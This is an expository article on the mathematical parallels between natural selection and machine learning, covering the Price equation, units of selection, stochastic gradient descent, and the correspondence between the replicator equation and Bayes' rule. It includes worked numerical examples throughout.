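# Formal equivalences between natural selection and learning algorithms

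## Selection, learning and what it means to call them equivalent

Natural selection changes a population when some variants leave more descendants than others and the descendants resemble their parents. A learning algorithm adjusts a model's numerical settings so that its outputs fit a set of examples better. The two subjects developed separately, one in biology and the other in statistics and computer science, but parts of their mathematics are the same. The Price equation, which biologists use to split the change in a population average into components, applies to averages of any kind. The replicator equation, which describes how fast a successful type's share of a population grows, has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. Under some conditions, a population that mutates in small steps changes much as a neural network's settings do under stochastic gradient descent (SGD),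 the method engineers use to train such networks.

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats natural selection, Bayesian updating, SGD and most other learning algorithms as special cases of "the same underlying process". If the same mathematics describes evolution and the training of a neural network, biologists' arguments about genes and organisms, such as those about when a gene can spread even though it harms the animals that carry it, might also hold for the network. Whether they do depends on the sense in which the two processes are the same and on what the arguments assume about selection.

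### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions under which a population evolves. Individuals differ from one another (variation), the variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and these differences in fitness are at least partly passed from parents to offspring (heredity). A type's fitness is the factor by which its share of the population grows or shrinks over a step.

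Lewontin's 1970 heredity condition required a correlation between the fitness of parents and the fitness of their offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the trait has to be heritable, but fitness does not. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects reproduction. Lewontin's 1980 version states the condition in terms of traits.

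The peppered moth meets all three conditions. It has a black form and a pale, speckled one. A single genetic locus determines the difference, with the black version of the gene dominant, so offspring inherit their colour from their parents. The forms differ in fitness because birds eat them at different rates. Over six years, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths in a rural garden near Cambridge, at night and onto the kinds of branches where the species naturally rests. He assumed that predators had eaten any moth missing four hours after sunrise, and he saw birds eat about a quarter of the missing ones. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) analysed the results after his death and estimated that a black moth's chance of surviving a day was 91% of a pale moth's, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. Among wild moths trapped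 nearby, the black share fell from 12% in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

The garden experiment by itself shows only that birds killed the moths. If colour did not pass to offspring, birds would still change the mix of moths alive at dusk, but the next generation would start again from the old mix. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling, and mostly sides with the view that it is only part of natural selection.

The three conditions can apply to nonliving things as well as to organisms. Lewontin stresses that they specify no mechanism of inheritance and require no struggle over scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will undergo selection if one divides faster. His most striking example is a test-tube experiment in which Sol Spiegelman's group mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, one of which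 resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. If the two started in equal amounts, the resistant type would outnumber the ordinary one by more than four to one after 8.2 minutes.

So the theory is general enough that it is reasonable to ask whether it covers neural networks. But Lewontin also gives a case that it does not cover. On the view of life's origin that he reports, the earliest complex molecules formed by ordinary chemical reactions, and none served as a template for others like it. Some compounds would presumably have formed faster or lasted longer than others, but Lewontin concludes that natural selection was impossible at that stage because there was no reproduction or heredity.

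### What "unit of selection" can mean

Much of the reasoning that someone might want to borrow from biology concerns units of selection, a phrase biologists have used to mean several things at once. *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), by the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates four questions that the phrase covers. The moths can illustrate each one.

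- What passes on its structure by copying? The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term replicator for anything that is copied, and Lloyd uses it in the narrower sense that the philosopher David Hull later gave it. In the moths it is the gene for colour. A moth is not a replicator, because a sexually reproducing animal does not copy itself whole.
- What meets the environment? Hull's interactor is the entity that "interacts, as a cohesive whole, directly with its environment", so that some replicators leave more copies than others. Here it is the moth, which a bird either sees or misses. Dawkins's older word for a similar role is "vehicle".
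- What benefits in the long run? Dawkins answers that surviving lineages of genes do, since moths die within days and gene copies can persist indefinitely. One could also answer that the species benefits, though Lloyd found nobody who defends that.
- What has the adaptations? Colour belongs to the moth. But "adaptation" has two senses, and on Lloyd's account the moths' darkening qualifies in only one of them. It is a product of selection, because dark moths became more common. It is not a piece of new engineering, because dark moths already existed in the ancestral population. The beaks of Darwin's finches, reshaped beyond the original range to suit particular foods, count in both senses.

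Mixing up these questions left biologists confused for about twenty years about group selection, the idea that selection can act on whole groups of animals. In the 1960s George Williams attacked the claim that groups have adaptations of their own. Sewall Wright's models required only the weaker claim that groups differ in success and so affect which genes spread. Williams's supporters thought they had refuted both claims. In 1987 John Maynard Smith, a leading critic of group selection, conceded that there had been "some semantic confusion" and that he might be partly responsible.

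The distinctions also matter because selection on different entities can favour opposite outcomes. Lewontin describes a mutant hereditary particle in the mould *Aspergillus*, carried in the cell fluid outside the nucleus. In cells containing both kinds, the mutant particle suppresses the normal one and increases, but a mould left with only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles favours the mutant, selection among moulds favours the normal type, and the mixture persists. Applied to a neural network, the same reasoning would imply that part of the network can benefit while harming the whole. The reasoning would require equivalents of both the particles (variants inside the network that multiply by displacing one another) and the moulds.

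### What SGD does to a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds another adjustable number called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed curve to the next layer. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) works through the example of a small network that reads handwritten Arabic digits from 64-pixel images. The network's three layers have 2,778 adjustable numbers in total. People usually call all of these numbers, including the biases, "the weights" and treat them as one long list, the weight vector.

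Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Alasmary uses half the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, averaged over the examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one slope for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Since the aim is to lower the loss, the algorithm moves every weight a little way against its slope. Fleuret, in *Stochastic gradient descent*, writes the step as

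w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

where w(t) is the weight vector at step t, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that the programmer picks.

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every step is expensive, so SGD estimates it from a random sample, the mini-batch, often of 32 to 256 examples. (Alasmary reserves the name SGD for samples of a single example. In common usage it covers any sample size.)

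A model with one weight, w, shows the whole procedure. Its output is wx, where w is 1.0, and η is 0.1. The dataset has three examples, each with an input x and a right answer y: x = 1 and y = 3, x = 2 and y = 5, and x = 1 and y = 1. The slope of the loss for one example is −(y − wx)x, which gives −2, −6 and 0.

Suppose the mini-batch contains the first two examples. The average slope is −4, and the update is

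w = 1.0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

The average loss on those two examples falls from 3.25 to 1.85. The full dataset would have given a slope of −2.67 and moved w only to about 1.27, so this sample moved w further than the full dataset would have. The other two possible pairs have slopes of −1 and −3. The average slope over all three pairs is −2.67, the same as for the full dataset, so a mini-batch gradient is right on average. If the next mini-batch is the third example alone, the slope at the new weight is +0.4 and w moves back to 1.36.

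Plain SGD keeps one weight vector and overwrites it at each step. After the first update, 1.4 replaces 1.0 in the computer's memory. The program in Fleuret's course works this way, subtracting the scaled gradient from each parameter in place. The weights 1.0 and 1.4 never exist side by side, and neither leaves more copies than the other because it performs better. Whether such a process can still count as selection depends partly on how much reproduction selection requires, which biologists and philosophers still dispute.

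The members of a mini-batch are training examples. As Alasmary notes, every mini-batch uses the same weights and only the data differ, so the variation is in the data and not among competing models. A mini-batch can still look like a population in a statistical sense, because an average over a sample replaces a single measurement. Frank says that sampling a batch of gradients turns gradient descent into a "quasi-population method".

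### Four grades of equivalence

People who call selection and learning equivalent may be making claims of quite different strength, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

The Price equation is a bookkeeping identity, meaning that it is true of any change by definition and predicts nothing without further assumptions. If the average height of a school class rises over a year, for example, part of the rise comes from which pupils left and the rest from the growth of those who stayed, and the two parts always add up to the total. Frank describes the equation as notation for change, and *Direct From Darwin* (2026), which derives training algorithms from Frank's work, calls it a "foundational, albeit tautological" description. Frank's general law, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, follows directly from the Price equation. The change in the parameters (Δθ) equals a force f, usually the slope of performance,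 rescaled by a matrix M that Frank calls the metric, plus a bias b such as momentum, plus noise ξ. Writing algorithms in this form helps show where they differ, but it cannot show that they work alike, because a process with no selection or learning would also fit, with all of its change in the bias and noise terms.

Two processes have the same update rule when one equation governs both after the variables are renamed. The discrete-time replicator equation multiplies each type's share by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood (the probability it gave the data) and divides by the average likelihood. Sharing an update rule is a much stronger claim than sharing an identity, because the rule determines the next state, and any theorem about one process also holds for the other.

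A limit equivalence holds only as some quantity goes to zero. Mutation and selection approximate gradient descent in this sense, as the size of mutations shrinks. Frank also uses a limit to get from populations to SGD. As the members of a population cluster around their average, the statistical slope of fitness across the population becomes an ordinary gradient at a point. But the population's movement shrinks to zero in the same limit, because selection shifts the average of a single trait by the trait's variance times the slope. With a slope of 0.5, reducing the variance from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the shift from 0.05 to 0.0005. SGD with the same slope and a learning rate of 0.1 always moves 0.05, because the programmer's learning rate η takes the place of the variance. Frank acknowledges the substitution, saying that in the limit other kinds of curvature replace the covariances. The different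 origin of the step size matters when reasoning about SGD as a very narrow population.

An analogy claims that two processes are alike without giving an equation that maps one onto the other. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025), for example, lists "mathematical motifs" that recur in evolution, the brain and machine learning, including "gradient-like flows" on some measure of error. The list may well suggest things to look for, but no result about evolving populations or neural networks follows from it.

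Two systems can share an exact, predictive update rule and still have different mechanisms. Take a capacitor of 100 microfarads discharging through a resistor of 100,000 ohms, and a sample of a radioactive isotope whose nuclei each have a 10% chance per second of decaying. The capacitor's voltage and the number of surviving nuclei obey the same equation, with both falling at a rate per second equal to a tenth of what remains. Both halve about every 6.9 seconds, and a physicist can use a formula worked out for one on the other. But a capacitor discharges because its stored charges push each other through the wire, whereas each nucleus decays independently of the rest. Halving the resistance makes the voltage halve in 3.5 seconds, but the isotope sample has no equivalent part to change. When five nuclei are left, the equation gives only an average over many such samples. A shared equation therefore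 lets us transfer conclusions that follow from the equation alone, but not conclusions about what would happen if someone intervened.

Biologists disagree about whether kin selection and group selection are equivalent. Models of kin selection explain helpful behaviour by the benefits that relatives receive, and models of group selection explain it by the success of groups that contain many helpers. The two can predict identical changes in gene frequencies. Lloyd's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Samir Okasha's argument that they may still represent different causal structures, so one can explain more accurately than the other why the behaviour spread in a given case. Others, including Stuart West and Andy Gardner, take the mathematical agreement to mean that the two theories are fully equivalent. A third camp denies that the models agree mathematically.

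## The Price equation as a description of any change in an average

George Price worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project, a science journalist and a computer developer at IBM before he turned to evolutionary theory at the Galton Laboratory in London, where he published his equation in 1970. The derivation starts from the definition of an average and uses only algebra, so the result holds for any population.

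### From an average to the equation

Suppose a population consists of several types, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, and the shares add up to 1. Each type also has a value zᵢ for some trait, such as height. To get the population's average, multiply each type's share by its trait value and add up the results:

z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ

Suppose a second population descends entirely from the first. Let qᵢ′ be the share of the new population that descends from type i, and let zᵢ′ be the average trait value among those descendants. The new average is Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′.

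The label i always refers to the ancestor, a convention that Frank (2012) admits is peculiar in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. If a woman 160 cm tall has a daughter who grows to 170 cm, the daughter counts towards the 160 cm type's share of descendants and raises that type's z′.

The change in the average is the new sum minus the old one. To separate its parts, add and subtract a mixed sum, Σ qᵢ′zᵢ, which pairs the new shares with the old trait values:

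Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢ′zᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + (Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢ′zᵢ)

Writing Δ for "new minus old", this becomes the frequency form of the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Σ (Δqᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′(Δzᵢ)

The sum containing Δqᵢ is the selection term. It gives the change in the average that would have occurred if the shares had shifted as they did but every descendant had matched its ancestor. The sum containing Δzᵢ is the transmission term, which includes every difference between ancestors and their descendants.

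Biologists more often use a covariance form. Define the relative fitness of a type as wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, the factor by which its share grew. The average relative fitness is Σ qᵢwᵢ = Σ qᵢ′ = 1. Since Δqᵢ = qᵢwᵢ − qᵢ, the selection term equals Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ. This is the average of w times z, minus the average of w (which is 1) times the average of z, and that is the definition of the covariance between w and z, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

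Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where E stands for an average over the ancestors.

Three equally common types show how the parts fit together.

| Trait value | Relative fitness | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The average trait value starts at 2. If descendants match their ancestors, it ends at 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 + 1/2 × 3 = 7/3, a rise of 1/3. The frequency form gives −1/6 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1/6 × 3 = 1/3. In the covariance form, the average of w times z is (0.5 + 2 + 4.5)/3 = 7/3, and subtracting the product of their averages, 1 × 2, leaves 1/3.

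Price also wrote the covariance as a slope times a variance. Here, the best-fitting straight line of fitness against trait value has a slope of 0.5 and the trait's variance is 2/3, so the covariance is 1/3. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) takes this version to capture Darwin's basic argument, because the selection term is zero if the trait does not vary or is not associated with fitness.

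Now suppose transmission is imperfect, and descendants of the type with trait value 3 average only 2.8. The transmission term is 1/2 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so the average rises to about 2.23 instead of 2.33. The shortfall is weighted by 1/2 because half of the new population descends from this type, even though it made up only a third of the ancestors. Mutation, a poorer environment or a systematic failure of offspring to resemble their parents would all enter the equation through the transmission term.

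### Selection within and between groups

The types in the derivation can be anything, including whole groups of individuals. Take groups of equal size, and let W and Z be the average fitness and average trait value of a group's members. Applying the equation to groups gives

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

where ΔZ is the difference between a group's members and their descendants. But ΔZ is itself a change in an average, so the same algebra applies inside each group and gives WΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz), with the covariance and the average now taken over that group's members. (The factor W appears because average fitness inside one group need not be 1.) Substituting this into the group equation produces the two-level form:

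Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within each group] + E(wΔz)

Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton both saw that this split is well suited to studying the evolution of altruism. Within any group, altruists are less fit than their non-altruistic neighbours, so the within-group covariance between altruism and fitness is negative. Groups with more altruists have higher average fitness, so the between-group covariance is positive. Altruism spreads if the between-group part outweighs the within-group part.

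The substitution can be repeated for groups of groups. It also changes which effects count as selection and which count as transmission. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, points out that transmission bias at one level is a mixture of selection and transmission bias at the level below. If the analyst indexes groups, competition among their members is included in the transmission term.

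The algebra does not restrict how the analyst draws the groups. If four individuals have trait values z of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and relative fitnesses w of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, and descendants have the same trait values as their ancestors, then the average trait value rises by 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.625, which is the average of w times z.

If individuals 1 and 2 form one group and 3 and 4 the other, the groups have average trait values of 0 and 1 and average fitness of 0.75 and 1.25. The covariance between those averages is 0.125, and the within-group part is zero because the trait does not vary inside either group. If 1 is grouped with 3 and 2 with 4, both groups have an average trait value of 0.5, so the between-group part is zero. In each group the member with the trait has 0.5 more fitness than the member without it, which gives a within-group covariance of 0.125. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 also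 makes the between-group part zero, but the within-group covariance is 0.25 in one group and zero in the other.

| Grouping | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The four individuals and their descendants are the same in each case, yet one analyst would report pure group selection and another pure individual selection, both with correct arithmetic. An analyst who indexed the groups {1, 3} and {2, 4} without looking inside them would report no selection, only a transmission bias of 0.125. The equation would hold even if someone grouped the individuals alphabetically, so it cannot by itself identify the unit of selection. To do that, a biologist has to know something about the individuals that is not in the table, such as whether 1 and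 2 share a burrow and whether sharing it affects how many young they raise.

Kin selection theorists divide the total differently, by regressing each individual's fitness on its own trait and on its social partner's trait. If the trait reduces its bearer's fitness by c, raises the partner's by b, and the partners' traits have a regression coefficient r (their relatedness), then selection favours the trait when br > c, which is Hamilton's rule. Because this division and the division into groups start from the same covariance, Gardner concludes that the long dispute between kin selection and group selection was "largely over nothing". That follows if the dispute was about how much the average changes, but Okasha's objection that the two approaches may represent different causal structures is about why it changes.

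### Price's general theory of selection

Price introduced *Selection and Covariance* (1970) as a preliminary report on "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general". Its example from outside biology is an academic course. If a student's chance of passing varies with IQ, and IQs don't change during the course, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter and those who finish. Price was surprised that nobody had noticed such a simple relation. He suspected that the mathematics of organisms with paired chromosomes had obscured it, and that someone would have spotted it long ago if humans carried four copies of each gene.

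In 1972 Price extended the equation to selection at several levels, and wrote that he meant it for deriving general relations and constructing theories "rather than for numerical calculation". In a manuscript from around 1970, published in 1995, long after his death, he complained that nobody had yet abstracted a general selection theory from genetics.

Mann retells some of the examples in that manuscript. A shopper picks the good apples out of a grocer's stock, so average quality is higher in the basket than in the shop. A chemist mixes solutions from several flasks, pouring more from the stronger ones, so the mixture is stronger than the average flask. Apples do not reproduce, so each apple in the basket counts as its own descendant. In Mann's numerical example, three apples have qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The shopper buys the best, so selection raises the average by 0.4, from 0.5 to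 0.9. If rough handling has also lowered every apple's quality by 0.05, the transmission term is −0.05 and the total change is 0.35.

On this definition, what Godfrey-Smith calls culling is fully selection, even without reproduction or heredity. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) applies Price's definition to social change but still distinguishes subset selection, which picks from what already exists, from generative selection.

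The Price equation has been applied in several fields. Mann extends it to traits without numerical values. For example, when a child takes only the red balls from a bin with equal numbers of red, green and blue balls, red's share rises by 2/3 and the other two shares each fall by 1/3. The selection term is then a list of these three changes. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the equation to songs that people learn from one another, with a singer's fitness depending on how many later singers he or she influenced. Frank and Bruggeman (2020), in *The Fundamental Equations of Change in Statistical Ensembles and Biological Populations*, found that physicists had independently published an equivalent equation for thermodynamic systems. Behavioural scientists have applied the Price equation to the successive actions of one animal, and Frank bases his force-metric-bias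 law for learning algorithms on it.

Gardner welcomes this breadth but reserves the term "selection covariance" for cases where one of the two variables is a fitness, meaning a factor that turns an old share of some whole into a new share. Every selection process gives rise to a covariance, but variables can also covary without selection. The heights and weights of a class of schoolchildren covary, for example, but a child's weight does not multiply his or her share of anything. When one variable is a fitness, Gardner identifies four things in the formula: the unit of selection is whatever carries the index i, the arena is the set of all such units, the character under selection is z, and the target of selection is w.

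In SGD, the single weight vector has a share of 1 before and after every update. Its relative fitness is therefore always 1, so the covariance is zero and the whole change is in the transmission term, including the step from 1.0 to 1.4 in the earlier one-weight model. To get a nonzero selection term, one would have to choose other entities and define their shares.

### The dispute over what an identity can explain

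The Price equation is a bookkeeping identity, so it cannot predict the next generation. In the example with three types, the average rose from 2 to 7/3. In the next generation it will rise by about 0.24 if each type's fitness stays the same, but it will fall if conditions reverse and the low type does best. The equation holds in both cases.

In 2012 the economist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared the Price equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the equation a tautology. Frank thinks he was the first to call it that, in 1995, and he did not mean it as an insult. Much of mathematics consists of showing that two expressions are equal, which is useful when the new form makes something easier to see. Gardner replies to the football comparison that a child who has never seen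 the game needs to be told that the aim is to score more goals. He thinks the equation defines selection, which no model of a particular population could do.

*The problem with the price equation* (van Veelen, 2020) sharpens this complaint, arguing that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless except under restrictive assumptions. The argument is against reading the slope in Price's slope-times-variance version as the effect of the trait on fitness. Suppose an individual with trait value z has z² offspring. The best-fitting line has a slope of 4 in a population with values 1, 2 and 3, but 6 in a population with values 2, 3 and 4. The slope changes with the population even though the rule relating the trait to fitness stays the same.

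Van Veelen's *The Generalized Price Equation* (2024) proposes a remedy, which is to write a separate Price-like equation for each statistical model of fitness. With a model that includes z², the coefficients are 0 for z and 1 for z² in both populations. All of these equations are identities and give the right total. Which one describes the biology depends on which model generated the data, and answering that ordinary statistical question takes enough data. In van Veelen's smallest example, one parent has a gene and two offspring, and the other has neither. The equation accounts perfectly for the gene's rise from half the population to all of it, and gives a slope of 2. But two parents are far too few to estimate the gene's effect, since the childless one may just have been unlucky.

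Gardner is right that the Price equation does not assume a straight-line relationship. If individuals with trait values z of 1, 2 and 3 have z² offspring each, the slope of 4 times the variance of 2/3, divided by the average of 14/3 offspring, is 4/7, which is exactly the change in the average trait value. Van Veelen is right that the slope of 4 is a property of that population at that moment and not of the trait. The two positions conflict only when someone applies the slope to another population or treats it as a cause. According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, the claim that Hamilton's rule is fully general rests on derivations that use the Price equation, which is why the argument has lasted so long.

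Okasha and Otsuka's *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* examines the equation's causal interpretation. A covariance between trait and fitness does not show that the trait affects fitness. Trees on rich soil, for example, might be both taller and more fertile even if height had no effect on fertility. Okasha and Otsuka also raise a less familiar problem, which remains even if any such association counts as selection. People usually take the selection term to be the part of the change that selection produced, and the transmission term to be the rest. To test that reading, Okasha and Otsuka ask how the average would have changed without selection, and how it would have changed without transmission bias.

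In the earlier example with three types, where the descendants of the highest type fell short by 0.2, the average rose by 0.233. With equal fitness, it would have fallen by 0.067, so selection made a difference of 0.3. With perfect transmission, it would have risen by 0.333, so transmission bias made a difference of −0.1. These differences add up to 0.2 rather than 0.233 because selection favored the type whose descendants fell short, so each factor changes how much the other matters. The Price equation's own terms, 0.333 and −0.1, do add up to 0.233, but 0.333 is the difference selection would have made if transmission had been perfect. These comparisons also assume that an individual's fitness does not alter its trait or its transmission. Okasha and Otsuka conclude that one cannot infer causes from the equation without first assuming a causal model. They compare inferring causes from the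 equation alone to confusing how much of the money in a purse is in coins with where the money came from.

The same goes for groups. Okasha and Otsuka use George Williams's example of deer, in which a herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow ones only because each fast deer does better. Herd speed and herd success covary positively, though speed evolved because it helps individual deer. The covariance could be just as large if living in a fast herd helped every member, including the slow ones. Individual and group effects can also cancel, leaving a between-group covariance of zero. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know how a slow deer would do if it joined the fast herd.

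Gardner defines between-group selection as the between-group covariance, so the deer count as a case of it, with the herd as the unit. Okasha and Otsuka reply that such a definition erases Williams's distinction between an adaptation of the group and a lucky side effect. Okasha and Otsuka's reading is the one that matters for anyone hoping to borrow biologists' reasoning about units of selection, because that reasoning is about which entities come to have traits that benefit them.

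The details of the causal account are still disputed. In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) argues that Okasha and Otsuka's use of counterfactuals is poorly justified and that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side would work better. Such a derivative measures how the result responds to a small change in one quantity while the others stay fixed.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, published in April, comes close to that idea from another direction. He reduces the Price equation to the product rule for finite differences. If a quantity is the product of b and x, and both change, then

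Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb

where x′ is the new value of x. Replace x with the shares and b with the trait values, add up over the types, and the result is the frequency form of the Price equation. Economists use the same rule to study wage gaps, and demographers use it to compare death rates.

Wage gaps show how the result depends on the analyst's choices. Suppose workers in one group average 12 years of schooling and earn $2 an hour for each year, or $24, while workers in another group average 10 years and earn $1.50 for each, or $15. Of the $9 gap, the formula attributes 2 × $2 = $4 to schooling and 10 × $0.50 = $5 to the difference in pay for the same schooling. The analyst could equally value the two-year difference in schooling at the second group's rate, in which case schooling accounts for $3 and unequal pay for $6. Frank notes that economists have spent decades on this choice of reference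 group, among other problems.

The Price equation leaves the same choice open. In the example with imperfect transmission, weighting the change in shares by the descendants' trait values instead of the ancestors' gives a selection term of 0.3, the same difference that Okasha and Otsuka attribute to selection in their test. Frank considers the split pure algebra until someone decides what to hold fixed and treats the coefficients as effects. He says that people who want to know how selection changes a population's average fitness and people who want to isolate selection as a force will keep preferring different splits, and he recommends understanding both.

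Frank also argues that this logic connects natural selection to backpropagation, the procedure that computes a neural network's gradient, because both use the chain rule to assign credit to parts of a system. The parallel is real, but the causes are better known in the neural network. The engineer has the network's complete formula, so each slope in the gradient is an actual effect on the loss. A biologist who regresses fitness on genes has data only on the individuals that happened to live, and has to assume that the slopes are causal effects.

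## The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

The Price equation takes a population's new shares as given and describes the change in the average. The replicator equation takes each type's fitness as given and works out the new shares, so it makes a prediction. If type i has share qᵢ and each of its members leaves fᵢ descendants on average, its next share is

qᵢ′ = qᵢfᵢ / f̄

where f̄ = Σ qⱼfⱼ is the population's average fitness. Bayes' rule revises the probability of a hypothesis Hᵢ in the light of some evidence E:

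P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

The likelihood, P(E | Hᵢ), is the probability of the evidence under hypothesis Hᵢ, and P(E) = Σ P(Hⱼ)P(E | Hⱼ) is the average likelihood over all hypotheses. The terms of Bayes' rule correspond one for one to those of the replicator equation.

| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- |
| Share of a type, qᵢ | Prior probability of a hypothesis, P(Hᵢ) |
| Fitness, fᵢ | Likelihood, P(E given Hᵢ) |
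| Average fitness, f̄ | Overall probability of the evidence, P(E) |
| New share, qᵢ′ | Posterior probability, P(Hᵢ given E) |

Suppose 90% of a population is type A and 10% is type B, and each A leaves one descendant while each B leaves three. Every 100 parents leave 90 A descendants and 30 B descendants, so the new shares are 75% and 25%.

Now suppose an inspector thinks there is a 90% chance that machine A is feeding a factory line and a 10% chance that machine B is. Machine A turns out 2% defective items and machine B 6%. The next item is defective. The overall probability of a defective item was 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.024, so the probability of A falls to 0.018/0.024 = 0.75 and the probability of B rises to 0.25. The likelihoods are 0.02 and 0.06 and the fitnesses were 1 and 3, but only the ratio matters, because the division removes any common factor. Each step, whether a defective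 item or a generation, triples the odds on B, so the numbers are 0.5 and 0.5 after the second step and 0.25 and 0.75 after the third.

Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) and Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2010, first version 2009) described this match independently. In a blog post, *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), Shalizi writes that he came to it after hearing a talk in 2003 about combining many classifiers into one prediction, with each classifier's weight falling exponentially with its number of errors. The same thing would happen in a very large genetic algorithm with no mutation, and the next day he realised that Bayes' rule also worked this way.

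The analogy with selection has helped in proving theorems about Bayesian updating. If selection drives a population towards the types with the highest long-run fitness, Bayesian updating should drive belief towards the hypotheses with the highest long-run likelihood, even when every hypothesis under consideration is false. Shalizi proved this under certain conditions and also derived the rate. For example, if a hypothesis falls short of the best one by 0.1 in average log-likelihood per observation, its probability relative to the best shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 observations. His first version of the argument wrongly implied that Bayesian updating always converges on the best hypothesis, because he had overlooked hypotheses that memorise the data. Each of these fits perfectly until its memorised stretch ends, and then one that has memorised a longer stretch replaces it. To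 prevent this, the prior must give such hypotheses little weight.

### Where fitness is not a likelihood

The replicator equation allows a type's fitness to depend on the rest of the population, whereas an ordinary likelihood does not depend on the probabilities assigned to the other hypotheses. Harper therefore describes Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation, and Shalizi calls it "a very limited special case" in a post.

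Selection and Bayesian updating can lead to different outcomes when fitness depends on the types' shares. Suppose there are two types and each one's fitness is 2 minus its own share, so rarity is an advantage. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the fitnesses are 1.1 and 1.9, and the next shares are about 0.84 and 0.16. The population moves towards an even split and stays there, whereas a Bayesian who kept receiving the same evidence would end up nearly certain of one hypothesis. Harper shows that near a stable mixture like this one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the current shares, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, still falls at every step. Here it falls from 0.51 to 0.31 in the first generation.

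A less obvious restriction appears only when the same types face several environments. Suppose two types of plant each produce 100 seeds. Type P makes 80 seeds that sprout in wet years and 20 that sprout in dry years, while type Q makes 40 and 60. After a wet year, P's share grows relative to Q's by a factor of 80/40, as does the credibility of a forecaster who gave wet weather an 80% chance relative to one who gave it 40%. In this case fitness is a likelihood, and each type's mix of seeds amounts to a forecast. But suppose a third type, R, makes 160 seeds for wet years and 40 for dry ones, so it outgrows P every year. No forecast can match R, because it would have to give both wet and dry weather a higher probability than P's forecast does, and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

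In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) prove a general version of this for two-player games. In the usual evolutionary model of a game, a strategy's growth rate is its average payoff against the opponent's mix of actions. Growth rates add over time, whereas fitness factors multiply, so a payoff has to match the logarithm of a likelihood. For example, if two strategies each earn 1 for matching the opponent's action and 0 otherwise, they behave like two hypotheses that give the matching action a probability of 0.73 and the other 0.27. But no set of hypotheses fits if one strategy dominates another, meaning that it pays at least as much against every action and more against some. For a player with two strategies, dominance is the only obstacle, but with three or more the match can fail even when no strategy dominates.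 One could restore the match by adding an outcome that never occurs and letting the weaker hypothesis assign it some probability, but the extra outcome would serve no other purpose.

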